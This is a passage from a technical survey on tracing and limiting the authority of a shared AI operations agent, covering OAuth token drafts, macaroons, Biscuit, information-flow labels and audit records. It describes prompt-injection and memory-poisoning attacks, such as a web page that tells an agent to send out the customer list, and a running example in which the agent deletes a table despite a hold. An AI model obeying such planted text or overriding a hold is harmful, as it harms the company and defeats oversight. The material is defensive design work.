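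Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, offer six versions of an actor chain. A company chooses whether services see the whole chain, part of it or only the current actor, and whether the chain relies on the server's statement alone or also on signatures from the agents. All versions give the task a fixed identifier, which makes it easier to match tokens from different steps. In the signed versions, each agent that passes work on must sign a statement tied to that identifier, the earlier history and the next service. Someone who stole only the payroll agent's login token could not forge this signature, but someone who stole its signing key could.

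These versions also relax the rule about earlier actors. If a token follows one of them, the visible chain is authoritative, so a service can base decisions on which agents handled the request earlier. Some versions hide information instead. The subject can be an alias that means nothing outside the task, and an investigator would then need the authorization server's help to learn that it stands for Ben.

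Designs differ on where to put the agents' signatures. In the design by Prasad and colleagues, the authorization server keeps the agents' signed statements and puts only a summary in the token. A database can check that the summary is continuous but cannot check the signatures itself. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs*, puts the signed statements in the token, where the database can verify them directly. Each statement covers the agent's identity, the subject it is acting for and the service it agreed to approach. If the payroll agent had never agreed to act for Ben, there should be no signed statement from it naming Ben.

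This approach makes tokens larger and requires a lot of key management, because a service must have a trusted way to look up the key of every agent whose statements it relies on. As McGuinness notes, a service gains no protection unless it rejects tokens that lack these statements, because a dishonest server can invent an agent's participation and leave the agent's statement out. A companion draft, *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026), has the authorization servers sign a receipt for each step instead. This is easier to adopt, but the service must again trust the servers.

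#### Tokens for a single transaction

A request that enters a company's network may pass through many internal services, and each needs to identify the person it is acting for. In *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), a central service issues one short-lived token at the start, and the other services pass it along unchanged. The token identifies the person in its "sub" field and also contains an identifier for the transaction and the name of the software that requested the token.

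The token can also contain details that must not change along the way. The example given is an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares. For the operations agent, the details could be the name of the table to delete, which is much more precise than "tables.delete". A database that compared the command with these details could refuse to delete any other table. However, the details come from the software that requested the token or from the token service, so they would show which table the software specified, not necessarily the one Ben meant.

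*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adds a token claim that identifies the first and latest agents and gives the total number that have taken part. If the operations agent used a planning agent, which used the clean-up agent, the claim would list the operations agent and the clean-up agent, with a count of three. The planning agent's software might still appear in a separate list of programs that requested tokens. For the full chain, Raut directs investigators to the token service's log. The count can also be too low, because an agent may pass on a token without asking for an updated one.

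The drafts define "act" in a transaction token differently. Raut's draft sets it to the agent that obtained the original access token and forbids any later change. McGuinness's draft has the token service add a new outermost "act" whenever another agent takes over, as in RFC 8693. After the clean-up agent takes over from the operations agent, the outermost "act" would name the operations agent under Raut's draft and the clean-up agent under McGuinness's. An investigator would need to know which draft the company followed.

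#### Where the proposals stand

Most of these documents are Internet-Drafts, working papers that expire after six months unless renewed. An individual draft has no official backing. A working-group draft has the support of the relevant committee but becomes a standard only after the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG) approves it.

| Proposal | Who signs | What it would show | Status in early December 2026 |
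|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation token (South and colleagues) | The user, or a provider for the user | This person authorised this agent within these limits | Research proposal |
| OIDC-A chain | The token's issuer | The issuer vouches for a consistent list of handovers | Research proposal |
| Actor profile (McGuinness) | The authorization server | Who is acting now, in a common format | Individual draft; the April version expired on 1 November |
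| Delegation chain (Liu and colleagues) | The authorization server, and optionally the agent handing over | The limits at each handover | Individual draft, due to expire on 8 December |
| Actor chains (Prasad and colleagues) | The authorization server, and in some versions each agent | The order of the agents, and in some versions that each took part | Individual draft, due to expire on 17 December |
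| Hop proofs (McGuinness) | Each agent that joins the chain | The agent agreed to act for this subject at this service | Individual draft, due to expire on 5 January 2027 |
| Transaction tokens (Tulshibagwale and colleagues) | The company's token service | The call belongs to a transaction for this person, with these details | Working-group draft, with consensus reached and submission to the IESG planned for December |
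| Agent extension (Raut) | The same token service | The first and latest agents, and how many took part | Individual draft, updated in October |

Expiry alone doesn't mean much, because authors often renew drafts late. But a company that wants to name both parties in its tokens today has one finished standard, RFC 8693, and one serious candidate for use inside its own network. A separate specification for carrying a person's identity from one company's systems to another's is further along. The IESG had approved it by June and it was awaiting publication, according to *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026), a report on one implementation. The specification transfers the identity but does not define a format for the history of handovers.

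### One subject per token

The main limit of all these formats for a shared agent is that each token has only one top-level subject. A request under RFC 8693 can list several target services but contains only one subject token. Tulshibagwale and colleagues allow exactly one transaction token in the header of each request, so the agent could not attach one for Ben and another for Ana.

None of the drafts defines how to represent several people instructing an agent at the same time, though some mention problems that sound similar. Liu and colleagues leave "diamond-shaped" delegation, in which several paths meet at one agent, to future extensions, but those paths could all begin with Ben. Prasad and colleagues do not define how to merge branches of a task, and they provide no way to change its subject. If Ben started a task and Ana took it over, the software would have to begin a new one. McGuinness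 rules out steps that several actors sign together, but these actors would usually be agents, not the people instructing them.

A company could make up its own solution. It could use a group such as "operations-team" as the subject, but then the token would identify only the team to the database, not the person, as with a shared account. Or it could add details to a transaction token, such as the identifier of Ben's message and the fact that Ana had ordered a hold. This would help an investigator a good deal, but other services would need custom code to act on it, because no standard defines what a second person in a token means for access.

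#### Choosing the right person

The formats work better if people take turns using the agent. The software in front of the agent can get a token with Ben as the subject for his request, and later one with Chloe as the subject for hers. The record is accurate only if the software chooses the right person each time.

Tulshibagwale and colleagues explicitly allow software to make this choice. A program inside the network can start a transaction, for instance when a scheduled job runs, and use whatever information it has to select the user. To identify that user, it can present a token it signed itself, or even unsigned data containing the user's name. The token service authenticates the program and checks that it may make such a request, but the service has no access to the team chat, so if the program picks the wrong person, the service will sign a token for that person.

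Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe have all signed in and the agent's software holds a token for each of them. At 14:20 the model acts on Ben's message, but the software picks Ana's token because she wrote most recently. The token is genuine, its audience is the operations agent, and its "may_act" claim lists that agent. Ana is allowed to change the database, so the deletion succeeds. The log records that the agent deleted the table for Ana, although she had told it fifteen minutes earlier not to.

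As with borrowed credentials, a wrong name would be worse than none. The signed chains would not help, because the agent did act and could truthfully sign a statement that it was using Ana's authority. If the agent had used Ben's token, a database that checked his permissions would have refused the command. The choice of token therefore determines both what the log contains and whether the deletion happens.

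Developers can make such mistakes less likely by having the software take the sender's identity from the chat platform, request a new token for each task and discard it afterwards. Raut also requires the code that exchanges tokens to sit outside the model. The model must not be able to call or skip this code, and tokens must never appear in the text the model reads. Otherwise, a malicious message could persuade the model to ask for somebody else's token. This is a good rule for any shared agent, but the code still needs some way to decide whose token to use.

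Identifying the person in a token is easy if a task begins with one message from one person, but harder for scheduled jobs. In Raut's flow for agents that start work by themselves, the token's subject is normally the agent, and no person appears. Under the rules of Tulshibagwale and colleagues, the same job could run with its creator as the subject. A nightly clean-up that Ben set up in March might therefore appear under his name at one company and under the agent's name at another.

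Choosing whom the token should name is even harder when several people shape a request in conversation. Ben might ask for old customer tables to be deleted, Chloe might limit this to tables from before 2020, and Ana might reply "fine, go ahead". A token for Ben would identify the person who had the idea, but the database should refuse that token. A token for Ana would get the tables deleted but make it look as though she had asked for the deletion. Both tokens would be valid, but neither would show that three people had shaped the request.

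## Can each instruction carry its own limited authority?

When the agent's software picks Ana's token for a task that Ben requested, Ben's instruction runs with permissions that only Ana has. A program that uses one party's authority to act for another is called a confused deputy. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

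Tymshare's customers could run a compiler (a program that translates source code) and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there. That directory also contained the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

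Hardy writes that the compiler "serves two masters", and it had no way to specify whose authority to use for each file. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the command only covered permissions for files. Hardy's preferred solution was a capability, a single reference that both identifies a file and permits writing to it. To make the compiler write to the billing file, the customer would then have had to supply a capability for that file, which the customer did not have.

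The operations agent works for Ana, Ben, Chloe and the company, and it is harder to repair than the compiler. Tymshare's programmers could find the lines of code that wrote the statistics and the lines that wrote the debugging output. A model chooses its next step during the conversation, so no fixed part of the program works only for Ben. *Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents with shared memory that use one person's login while working for another, which can happen without anyone being malicious.

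A capability token applies Hardy's idea to services on a network. It grants a specific power, and its holder can narrow it before passing it on. South lists the lack of a clear way to narrow authority between agents and their sub-agents among the unsolved problems, and capability tokens are good at this kind of narrowing.

### A token for Ben's request

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a capability token that consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and one signature. The signature is an HMAC, a fingerprint computed from a secret key and a piece of text. Anyone with the key can recompute the fingerprint, but nobody can produce it without the key or work out the key from it.

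Suppose that at 14:02 Ben asks the agent to search the logs for tables that nobody uses. The log service has a secret root key, K, and has issued a general macaroon with the identifier "ops-31" to a gateway, a program that the company runs between the chat and the agent. The gateway turns it into a narrower token for Ben's request:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "ops-31")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "operation = read logs")
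s2 = HMAC(s1, "task = 4417")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < 14:12")
```

The log service computed s0 when it issued the general macaroon. The gateway can compute the other three signatures by itself, because each signature serves as the key for the next. The gateway gives the agent the identifier, the three caveats and s3, but keeps the earlier signatures to itself. When the agent presents the token, the log service recomputes all four signatures, compares the last one with s3, and checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

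To remove the time limit, the agent would need s2, which it cannot compute from s3. If it changed "read" to "delete", s1 and every later signature would differ, and the log service would reject the token. The agent could add a caveat such as "time < 15:00", but all caveats must hold, so the token would still expire at 14:12. It could also add a useful caveat, such as a limit to a single log file, before handing the token to a sub-agent.

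This protects the company only if the gateway keeps s0 away from the agent. An agent that holds s0 can build a token for anybody's request, so it is still a confused deputy. The gateway also has to know what Ben is allowed to do. Otherwise, it could use a general macaroon for the database to build him a token for deleting tables.

The task caveat is weaker than it looks because the log service has no information about what task 4417 is. If the service relies on a task number that the agent's software puts in each request, the software could attach the same number to work for Chloe. The number is still useful to an investigator if the gateway has stored Ben's message under 4417 and the log service records the number with each request.

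Narrow tokens take so little computing time to make that a company could easily issue a new one for every instruction. In a Python version that Birgisson and colleagues measured on the hardware of the time, adding a caveat took about 55 microseconds and verifying a macaroon took about 96.

### Requiring a named person's approval

A macaroon can also require proof from another service, through what is called a third-party caveat. Suppose that the company lets Ben have a table deleted if Ana agrees. The gateway starts from a macaroon for the database and restricts it to deleting one table, customers_2016. It then adds the requirement for Ana's approval:

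1. The gateway picks a new random key, R. It encrypts R and the condition "Ana approved deleting customers_2016" so that only the company's approval service can read them.
2. It encrypts a second copy of R with the macaroon's current signature, so that the database can recover R later. Both encrypted pieces go into the caveat.
3. The agent's software sends the piece with the condition to the approval service, which asks Ana to log in and shows her the request.
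4. If Ana agrees, the approval service uses R to create a second macaroon, called a discharge, which might expire after a minute.
5. The agent's software ties the discharge to the first macaroon, so that a dishonest service that receives it cannot use it elsewhere, and sends both to the database.
6. The database recovers R, checks both chains of signatures and deletes the table.

Ana had told the agent at 14:05 to hold all changes, so she would presumably have refused at step 3. The agent would then have had no discharge to present, so the database would have rejected the command.

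The database can check the approval without knowing that it came from Ana, because the condition is encrypted. Birgisson and colleagues count this as a privacy advantage, but it makes tracing harder because the database's log could show a properly approved deletion with neither Ben's name nor Ana's. A company that wants to trace actions should keep the approval service's records, or have the gateway add the names in a readable caveat.

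All caveats must hold, so requiring approval from both Ana and Chloe is easy. Letting either of them approve needs an extension, which Birgisson and colleagues only sketch.

### How Biscuit tokens differ

Only the service that issued a macaroon can check it, since the check requires the root key and anyone with that key can forge tokens. If Ben's task involves five services, each has to issue its own macaroon or ask the issuer to check the one it receives.

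Biscuit, a later format, uses public-key signatures instead. The issuer signs with a private key, and any service can check the token with the matching public key, which is useless for forging. A Biscuit token is a chain of signed blocks. The first grants rights, and a holder can append blocks that restrict them without contacting the issuer. The restrictions on Ben's log search could look like this:

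```
check if operation("read"), resource("logs");
check if task(4417);
check if time($t), $t < 2026-12-01T14:12:00Z;
```

The language is a version of Datalog, a simple logic language. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) explains why the format's makers did not just copy macaroons. A macaroon's caveat is basically a string of bytes, so every developer has to invent a way to write and test conditions. A common language makes the log service and the database less likely to interpret the same limit differently.

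Biscuit can also make an approval easier to trace. A token can include a block signed with an outside party's key, and according to the source code on docs.rs, a reader can trust that the block came from the holder of that key. If Ana signed her approval this way, the database could verify and record it. An investigator would still need a reliable list of who holds each key.

Neither format replaces logging in. According to its documentation, Biscuit is not an authentication protocol, and a system such as OAuth can deliver its tokens. Madden (2024) explains that macaroons can also serve as OAuth tokens, with the usual expiry time and scope written as caveats. Madden also gives a good reason not to use them, which is that macaroons have no standard.

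### Who used the capability?

An old objection to capabilities is that they work for whoever presents them, so a log can show that somebody had permission to delete a table, but not who that was. A system that checks a list of permitted users has to know who is asking, and can therefore record the name.

Miller, Donnelley and Karp (2007), in *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems*, considered this the only serious unanswered criticism of capabilities. They answered it with a protocol called Horton, which attaches a responsible party to each capability as it passes from one person to another.

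Suppose Ana has access to a report and wants to share it with Ben. If she gave him a copy of her capability, the report service would attribute his actions to her. Under Horton, her software instead requests a separate access point for Ben. The service creates it, labels it with Ben's identity, seals it so that only his software can open it, and returns it through Ana. The service then logs requests made through that access point under Ben's name. If Ben misuses it, the service can shut it off without affecting Ana's access.

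The package is sealed for Ben to prevent false blame. If Ana could open it, she could send requests that the service would log as Ben's. Even with the seal, she could substitute a fake access point of her own and let Ben blame the service for what the fake one did. Ben's software therefore also sends back a reply that only the real service can open.

Horton cannot verify that Ben exists. Ana could invent him and blame him for her own actions, so Miller and colleagues propose that the service blame Ben instead of Ana only after it has determined that he is independent of her. This is a small problem in a company with verified accounts.

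A shared agent causes a bigger problem. Horton groups pieces of software under a person's name on the assumption that they all behave as that person intends. But the operations agent could hold access points labelled for all three people in the same process. If it used Ana's for Ben's task, Horton would record the action under Ana's name, just as OAuth would. The protocol therefore answers the objection only where each person has their own software.

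### Copies and revocation

Anyone who copies a basic macaroon can use it until it expires. One remedy is to bind the token to a private key, so that a thief needs both. Birgisson and colleagues describe a caveat that does this by requiring the holder to sign a message with the key. Madden lists OAuth's equivalent, a field called "cnf", among the fields that can become caveats.

Binding a token to the agent's key stops a thief from using the token, but it doesn't stop the agent from using Ana's token while working for Ben, because the agent uses the same key for both tasks. A company could run each task in a separate process with its own key, so that a token for Ana's task would fail in the process working for Ben. But the agent could then no longer freely use everything it has learned in the channel, and that ability is much of the reason for sharing an agent.

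Capability tokens can also deal with OAuth's timing problem, where a token issued at 14:00 would still have worked after Ana's hold at 14:05. The gateway could add a caveat that requires a statement, valid for one minute, that no hold is in force. After Ana's message, the company's software would stop issuing these statements, and any token that needed one would be useless by 14:06. This requires an extra request every minute, and work stops if the service that issues the statements goes down.

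Biscuit leaves revocation to the company, which has to keep its own list of cancelled tokens. Each block has its own identifier, so services can reject every token that contains the block for Ben's task, including the narrower copies that sub-agents made from the original token. Chloe's tokens keep working.

Software that can send hundreds of commands a minute can send thousands in ten minutes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory between sessions, describes a proposal that limits the number of unauthorized operations instead of the time available for them. Another proposal makes a sub-agent's authority expire automatically soon after the parent agent stops running.

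### Following information inside the agent

Even a very narrow token can serve the wrong person. Suppose Chloe asks the agent to pay a supplier, and her token permits exactly one payment of the right amount. The agent takes the account number from a message Ben posted, and the number is wrong. The payment passes every check on the token, but Ben has in effect decided where Chloe's money goes. *Always-On Agents* makes a related point, that narrowing an agent's authority does not help if corrupted memory leads the agent to a permitted tool that is wrong for the task.

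To catch this, the software has to track where the account number came from. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, gave the first formal definition of when a program is free of confused-deputy attacks. The paper relates that definition to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted data can influence something that should be trusted.

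CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, applies this idea to agents. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads outside material, such as emails, but cannot use any tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before any tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's rules, even if a malicious email has fooled the second model.

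In Chloe's case, the account number would carry a label showing that it came from Ben's message, and a rule could require payment account numbers to come from the supplier register. The label also provides evidence that tokens don't, because it connects part of an action to the message it came from.

#### How labels combine

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives exact rules for combining labels. If the agent makes something new out of two pieces of data, only people who may read both pieces may read the result (the intersection of the readers), and anyone who could have written either piece may have influenced it (the union of the writers).

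| | Permitted readers | Possible writers |
|---|---|---|
| Server logs | Ana, Ben, Chloe | Ana |
| Salary list | Chloe | Chloe |
| Summary of both | Chloe | Ana, Chloe |

If the agent tried to post this summary in the team chat, the software would block the post, because Ana and Ben can read the chat but are not permitted readers of the summary.

The list of writers shows only who could have contributed, while an investigator wants to know who did. If the model reads a conversation in which all three people have spoken, everything it writes afterwards has all three as possible writers. Costa and colleagues mention that the software could narrow the list by looking for a smaller set of messages that leads the model to a similar answer and keeping only those messages' labels. They left this method out of their own system for simplicity.

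#### What the checks cost

Their system, FIDES, hides untrusted data from the main model behind a placeholder. The model can pass the placeholder to a tool or query an isolated model about the contents. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, with attacks hidden in the data that the agent reads. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. With the label checks on, none succeeded after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had misclassified. They did not count attacks that only distorted text, such as by making a summary misleading.

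FIDES with the checks switched off still let 21 attacks through, while an ordinary agent with the checks on let none through. The checks therefore provided the security, and the placeholders were meant to save some tasks that the checks would otherwise block. The table shows the share of tasks each version completed when nobody was attacking.

| Tasks | No protection | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
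|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

These are heavy losses, but GPT-4o is an old model. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, a stronger model, so a current model would probably do better still. Other losses would remain because the rules are meant to block those tasks. Many of the banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also a normal way for colleagues to hand over work.

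Each setting in AgentDojo has one user, and Costa and colleagues treat everything the user writes as trusted. Under the same rule, Ben's messages in the team chat would be as trusted as Ana's. Costa and colleagues' formal model allows labels that name individual writers, but the integrity labels in their experiment only distinguished trusted data from untrusted.

### Runtimes that check every operation

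*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) combines capabilities and labels in one runtime, the software that starts an agent and carries out its operations. An operation goes ahead only if the process has the right capability, the operation is within the current task's limits, a fixed rule or a person allows it, and enough of the task's budget is left. Sending data requires a separate check of the labels, which can include the names of principals.

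All the conditions must hold, so one person's approval cannot make up for a missing capability. In the variation where Chloe taps "yes", the deletion would still fail if the process working on Ben's task had no capability to change the database. The runtime also keeps evidence separate from authority. A record that Ana approved a similar deletion last week helps explain that deletion, but the agent cannot use it as permission for today's.

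Zhang reports that the runtime completed all 33 test tasks safely, with no unauthorized effects and no wrongful refusals in 119 checks of each kind. All 12 workflow runs with a real model were also safe. Zhang warns against reading these results as general rates, and the samples are too small to support that reading. If the 12 runs were a random sample, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing 12 safe runs with a true failure rate of 22%. The reported totals do not separate cases in which several people instruct the same agent.

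### Authority that outlasts the conversation

Labels are of little use if they disappear when the agent saves a note. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) gives the example of a web page containing an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever somebody mentions backups. The agent saves a summary of the page in its own words. Weeks later the note looks like the agent's own, and the agent acts on it. Louck calls this laundering, and argues that designs like CaMeL and FIDES are vulnerable to it because they protect a single session and treat memory as clean.

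Louck's remedy is origin-bound authority. When the agent saves an item, software outside the model records which channel it came through, and that channel determines how the item may be used. Items from the user or a trusted tool can justify an action, the agent's own notes can inform an action but not justify it, and outside material can do neither. Anything the agent derives from outside material inherits the lowest level of authority, however harmless its wording.

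An action based on untrusted material can then go ahead only if two independent trusted sources confirm the critical detail, such as a payee's account number, or the user authorises that exact action. The authorisation works once, and changing the account number or the amount cancels it. For tracing, this kind of authorisation is much better than general consent because it ties a person to a specific action.

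Louck reports that no attack succeeded against this system across eight models, while attacks on other kinds of defence succeeded up to 68% of the time. Louck also checked all 3,270 reachable states of a small formal model of the design. Both results assume that the software labels each channel correctly. The design treats another user's message as untrusted outside material, which suits a personal assistant. In a team chat, the company would first have to decide whose messages count as the user's.

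#### Summaries with several sources

Two other systems have similar rules. In *ClawMMU* (2026), a summary gets the lowest authority of any of its inputs, and only the owner can raise that authority. If the owner revokes a source, everything derived from it becomes invalid. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the limit to each claim that could affect an action, and allows an exception only if the platform has recorded a release for the same user, target and scope.

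This difference matters for the summary the operations agent might have written at 14:10, which credited Ben's request to the whole team and left Ana's name off the hold. If the whole summary gets the lowest authority among its sources, Ben's request can no longer pass for a team decision. But Ana's hold also drops to Ben's level, and an agent that weighs instructions by their authority might then ignore it. Labelling each claim separately keeps the hold at Ana's level.

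#### Security against usefulness

*SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested Louck's method on a different benchmark, with four models. The method again stopped nearly all attacks, but it also made the agents forget most of what the user had asked them to remember. Louck had reported no loss of usefulness, but had measured whether legitimate actions could still go ahead after confirmation, while Li and colleagues measured whether the agent could repeat what it had been told to keep. Li and colleagues were also comparing Louck's method with their own.

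| | Successful attacks | Requested memories recalled |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 11–50% | 72–80% |
| Louck's method | 0.5–2.7% | 2–10% |
| SAFE-Mem | 1.5–6.2% | 83–86% |

SAFE-Mem does better because it labels each claim with what its source may establish and for whom, rather than simply accepting or rejecting a memory. A claim from a web page can establish what the page said, but it cannot become the user's own preference or permission.

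SAFE-Mem is the most relevant of these systems to a shared agent because of its "for whom" part. Each person's statements have authority over that person only. If Ben writes "Ana is fine with deleting the tables", the agent can report that Ben said so, but the sentence does not count as Ana's permission.

Li and colleagues used one person's memory for all the cases behind the table. They also ran a smaller test on an agent that answers questions about patient records using a memory shared by several users. In the attack, one user asks ordinary-looking questions that plant false reasoning in the memory, so that a colleague who later asks about one patient gets another patient's records. SAFE-Mem prevented every such attack from being carried out. But because one of the users is an attacker, the test doesn't cover two honest colleagues with different permissions who give the same agent conflicting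 instructions, as Ben and Ana did. The experiments by Costa and colleagues and by Louck don't cover this case either.

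## What should the log record, and who should keep it?

Access tokens often expire within minutes, so an investigator who looks into the 14:20 deletion a week later will depend on audit records. An audit record is a stored entry that links an action to its requester, its authority and its result. The chat platform, the agent's software and the database may each hold part of this information, so the investigator needs a way to combine them.

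In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose a design that would work even when the systems belong to different companies. In their example, a customer asks their agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the customer ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. If the three agents keep unconnected logs, the customer can't find out which one made the mistake.

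### Four records and a shared identifier

The design has four kinds of record:

- An interaction record contains what people and agents write to each other, such as prompts, replies, approvals and refusals.
- An action record describes an operation at the point where it took effect, such as a command that a database carried out.
- A delegation record shows that one party gave authority to another, and within what limits.
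- An authorization transition record shows a change in what the agent may do, such as a new grant, an approval or a revocation.

An agent's permissions can change several times while it works. An auditor who reads the authorization transition records in order can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment.

All records from one workflow share a trace identifier. A record can also have a parent identifier, which points to the event that led to it. The agent's software sends both identifiers with each request, either in the request's header or inside the access token. Each system can then store its own records, and an auditor can collect all the records with the same trace identifier.

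### The deletion as a set of records

Kühlewind and Birkholz give samples of every kind of record except the interaction record and treat their field names as placeholders. The records below adapt their format. The gateway between the chat and the agent writes the first three, and the database writes the last.

```json
{ "event_id": "int-201", "trace_id": "ops-77",
  "type": "interaction", "timestamp": "2026-12-01T14:02:00Z",
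  "actor": { "type": "user", "id": "ben" },
  "content": "Clear out old customer tables" }

{ "event_id": "int-202", "trace_id": "ops-77",
  "type": "interaction", "timestamp": "2026-12-01T14:05:00Z",
  "actor": { "type": "user", "id": "ana" },
  "content": "Hold all database changes until Monday" }

{ "event_id": "auth-31", "trace_id": "ops-77", "parent_id": "int-202",
  "type": "authorization_transition", "timestamp": "2026-12-01T14:05:01Z",
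  "previous_state": { "scope": ["tables.read", "tables.delete"] },
  "new_state": { "scope": ["tables.read"] },
  "actor": { "type": "user", "id": "ana" } }

{ "event_id": "act-455", "trace_id": "ops-77", "parent_id": "int-201",
  "type": "action", "timestamp": "2026-12-01T14:20:00Z",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "operations-agent" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "ben" },
  "action": { "operation": "delete_table", "target": "customers_2016" },
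  "authorization": { "scope": ["tables.delete"] } }
```

These records could show an auditor that someone logged in as Ben asked for a clean-up, and three minutes later someone logged in as Ana ordered a hold. The gateway then removed the agent's permission to delete tables, but at 14:20 the database accepted a deletion under a scope the agent should no longer have had. The hold therefore failed somewhere between the gateway and the database, perhaps because the agent still had a token from 14:00. The auditor can find this mismatch by comparing two fields, without interpreting what anybody wrote.

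The link to Ben is less reliable than it looks. The database recorded the command's time and target directly, but it copied "parent_id" and "on_behalf_of" from the agent's request. If the agent's software attached the wrong message, the database's record is wrong too.

The records also don't show whether the agent received the hold. The second record shows only that Ana's message reached the gateway. To show that the agent received a message, the gateway would have to log each delivery and which running process received it.

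Whether the log shows a conflict depends on how the company treats a hold. If the gateway had handled Ana's message as ordinary chat, it would not have written the third record, and the deletion would not conflict with any recorded permission. The auditor would then have to read the messages and decide whether Ana's was binding.

#### Two problems for a shared agent

In this example both messages have the trace identifier "ops-77", but the software could instead start a new trace for each person's request. Ana's hold would then have a different identifier, and an auditor who collected the records of Ben's request would not find the hold. Using one trace for the whole channel would avoid this, but would also mix the deletion with dozens of unrelated tasks. A better solution is for the action record to list the other instructions that were in force, whichever trace they belong to.

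The second problem is that a delegation chain can misstate where the agent's authority came from. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample action record, the chain starts with the user and ends with the agent. This makes sense for a personal assistant, because the user gives the agent some of their own authority. But Ben had no permission to delete tables, so he could not have passed it on. An accurate delegation record would show the company granting that permission to the agent's service account, probably months earlier and under yet another trace identifier.

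### Attribution in SARC and PROV

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, describes a framework for enforcing rules while an agent runs, and requires every entry in its trace to include six items:

- the chain from the original principal through each agent
- the agent that planned the action
- the agent that carried it out
- the tool
- the authority in force
- the rules that the system checked, with the results

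The trace also contains the state before and after each action. If an agent uses a sub-agent, the trace has to include all of the sub-agent's entries in full, because a summary would hide who decided what.

The authority in force is the set of permissions that every party in the chain shares. Ben and the operations agent share only two, reading logs and opening tickets, so a system that followed SARC should have refused the deletion.

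Besanson also wrote a program that checks a trace against the declared rules, without access to the model or its prompts. Among other things, it checks that each action has a chain of parties and that they share at least one permission. Read literally, this check would allow the deletion at 14:20, because a shared permission to read logs is enough. A company would need a separate rule that the shared permissions must cover the action itself. The program also can't detect that the software put the wrong person at the start of the chain.

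W3C PROV, a general standard from 2013 for describing where things came from, is more flexible. It links entities (such as a message), activities (such as a deletion) and agents, a term that in PROV covers people and organisations as well as software. In simplified notation, part of the story would look like this:

```
wasAttributedTo(message-201, ben)
wasAttributedTo(message-202, ana)
used(deletion, message-201)
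wasAssociatedWith(deletion, operations-agent)
actedOnBehalfOf(operations-agent, ben, deletion)
```

PROV allows any number of these statements, so a trace can show that the operations agent acted on behalf of both Ben and Chloe in the same activity. But PROV has no standard way to record that the agent received Ana's hold and disregarded it. If the software wrote that the deletion "used" Ana's message, a reader might think she had contributed to the request. PROV also doesn't require a company to record any particular statements, so a trace that leaves out every person can still be valid.

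*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to AI agents in scientific workflows. It treats each call to a model as an activity linked to the prompt, the model and the response, and does the same for tool calls. This would help an investigator see which text the model was given when it chose a table, but a team would have to use PROV's ordinary statements to add who wrote each part of that text.

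| | Kühlewind and Birkholz | Besanson | PROV and PROV-AGENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | One "on behalf of" party in the samples | The first party in the chain | Any number of people |
| Who planned and who executed | One actor in the samples | Separate fields | Separate activities, if the software records them |
| Authority used | Scope and expiry time | Permissions shared along the chain | No standard field |
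| Rules checked | No field in the samples | Each rule and its result | No standard field |
| Instruction the agent did not follow | A separate interaction record | No field | No standard statement |

### Minimum fields for a shared agent

None of these formats is enough by itself for the team chat, but a company could combine them. The table lists a reasonable minimum set of items to record and the system that can best supply each one.

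| Field | Entry for the deletion | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Verified requester | Ben, signed in with a password and a security key | Chat platform |
| Channel and message | Operations channel, message 201 | Chat platform |
| Competing instructions | Message 202 from Ana, delivered to the agent at 14:05 | Gateway |
| Rule applied | "A hold from a database administrator blocks all changes", version 3; not enforced | Gateway |
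| Requester's own permissions | Read logs, open tickets | Company directory |
| Authority used | The service account's permission to delete tables, granted by the IT department | Authorization server |
| Approval | Nobody asked for one | Approval service |
| Owner and software | IT engineer; configuration 12, process 8841 | Agent's runtime |
| Operation and result | Deleted customers_2016 at 14:20 | Database |
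| Links | Event, parent and trace identifiers | Every system |

The requester field should record how the person signed in, since a stolen password is a more plausible explanation for a strange request than a stolen security key. It should also allow several names, or the value "unknown". If the software has to enter exactly one person, it will sometimes guess, and later readers won't be able to tell which names were guesses.

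Competing instructions are harder to record because somebody has to decide which ones are relevant. If the model decides, it may leave out the message it overlooked when it acted. The gateway could follow a simpler rule and list every hold still in force, plus every message sent to the agent since the task began. The list would be short for the 18 minutes between Ben's message and the deletion.

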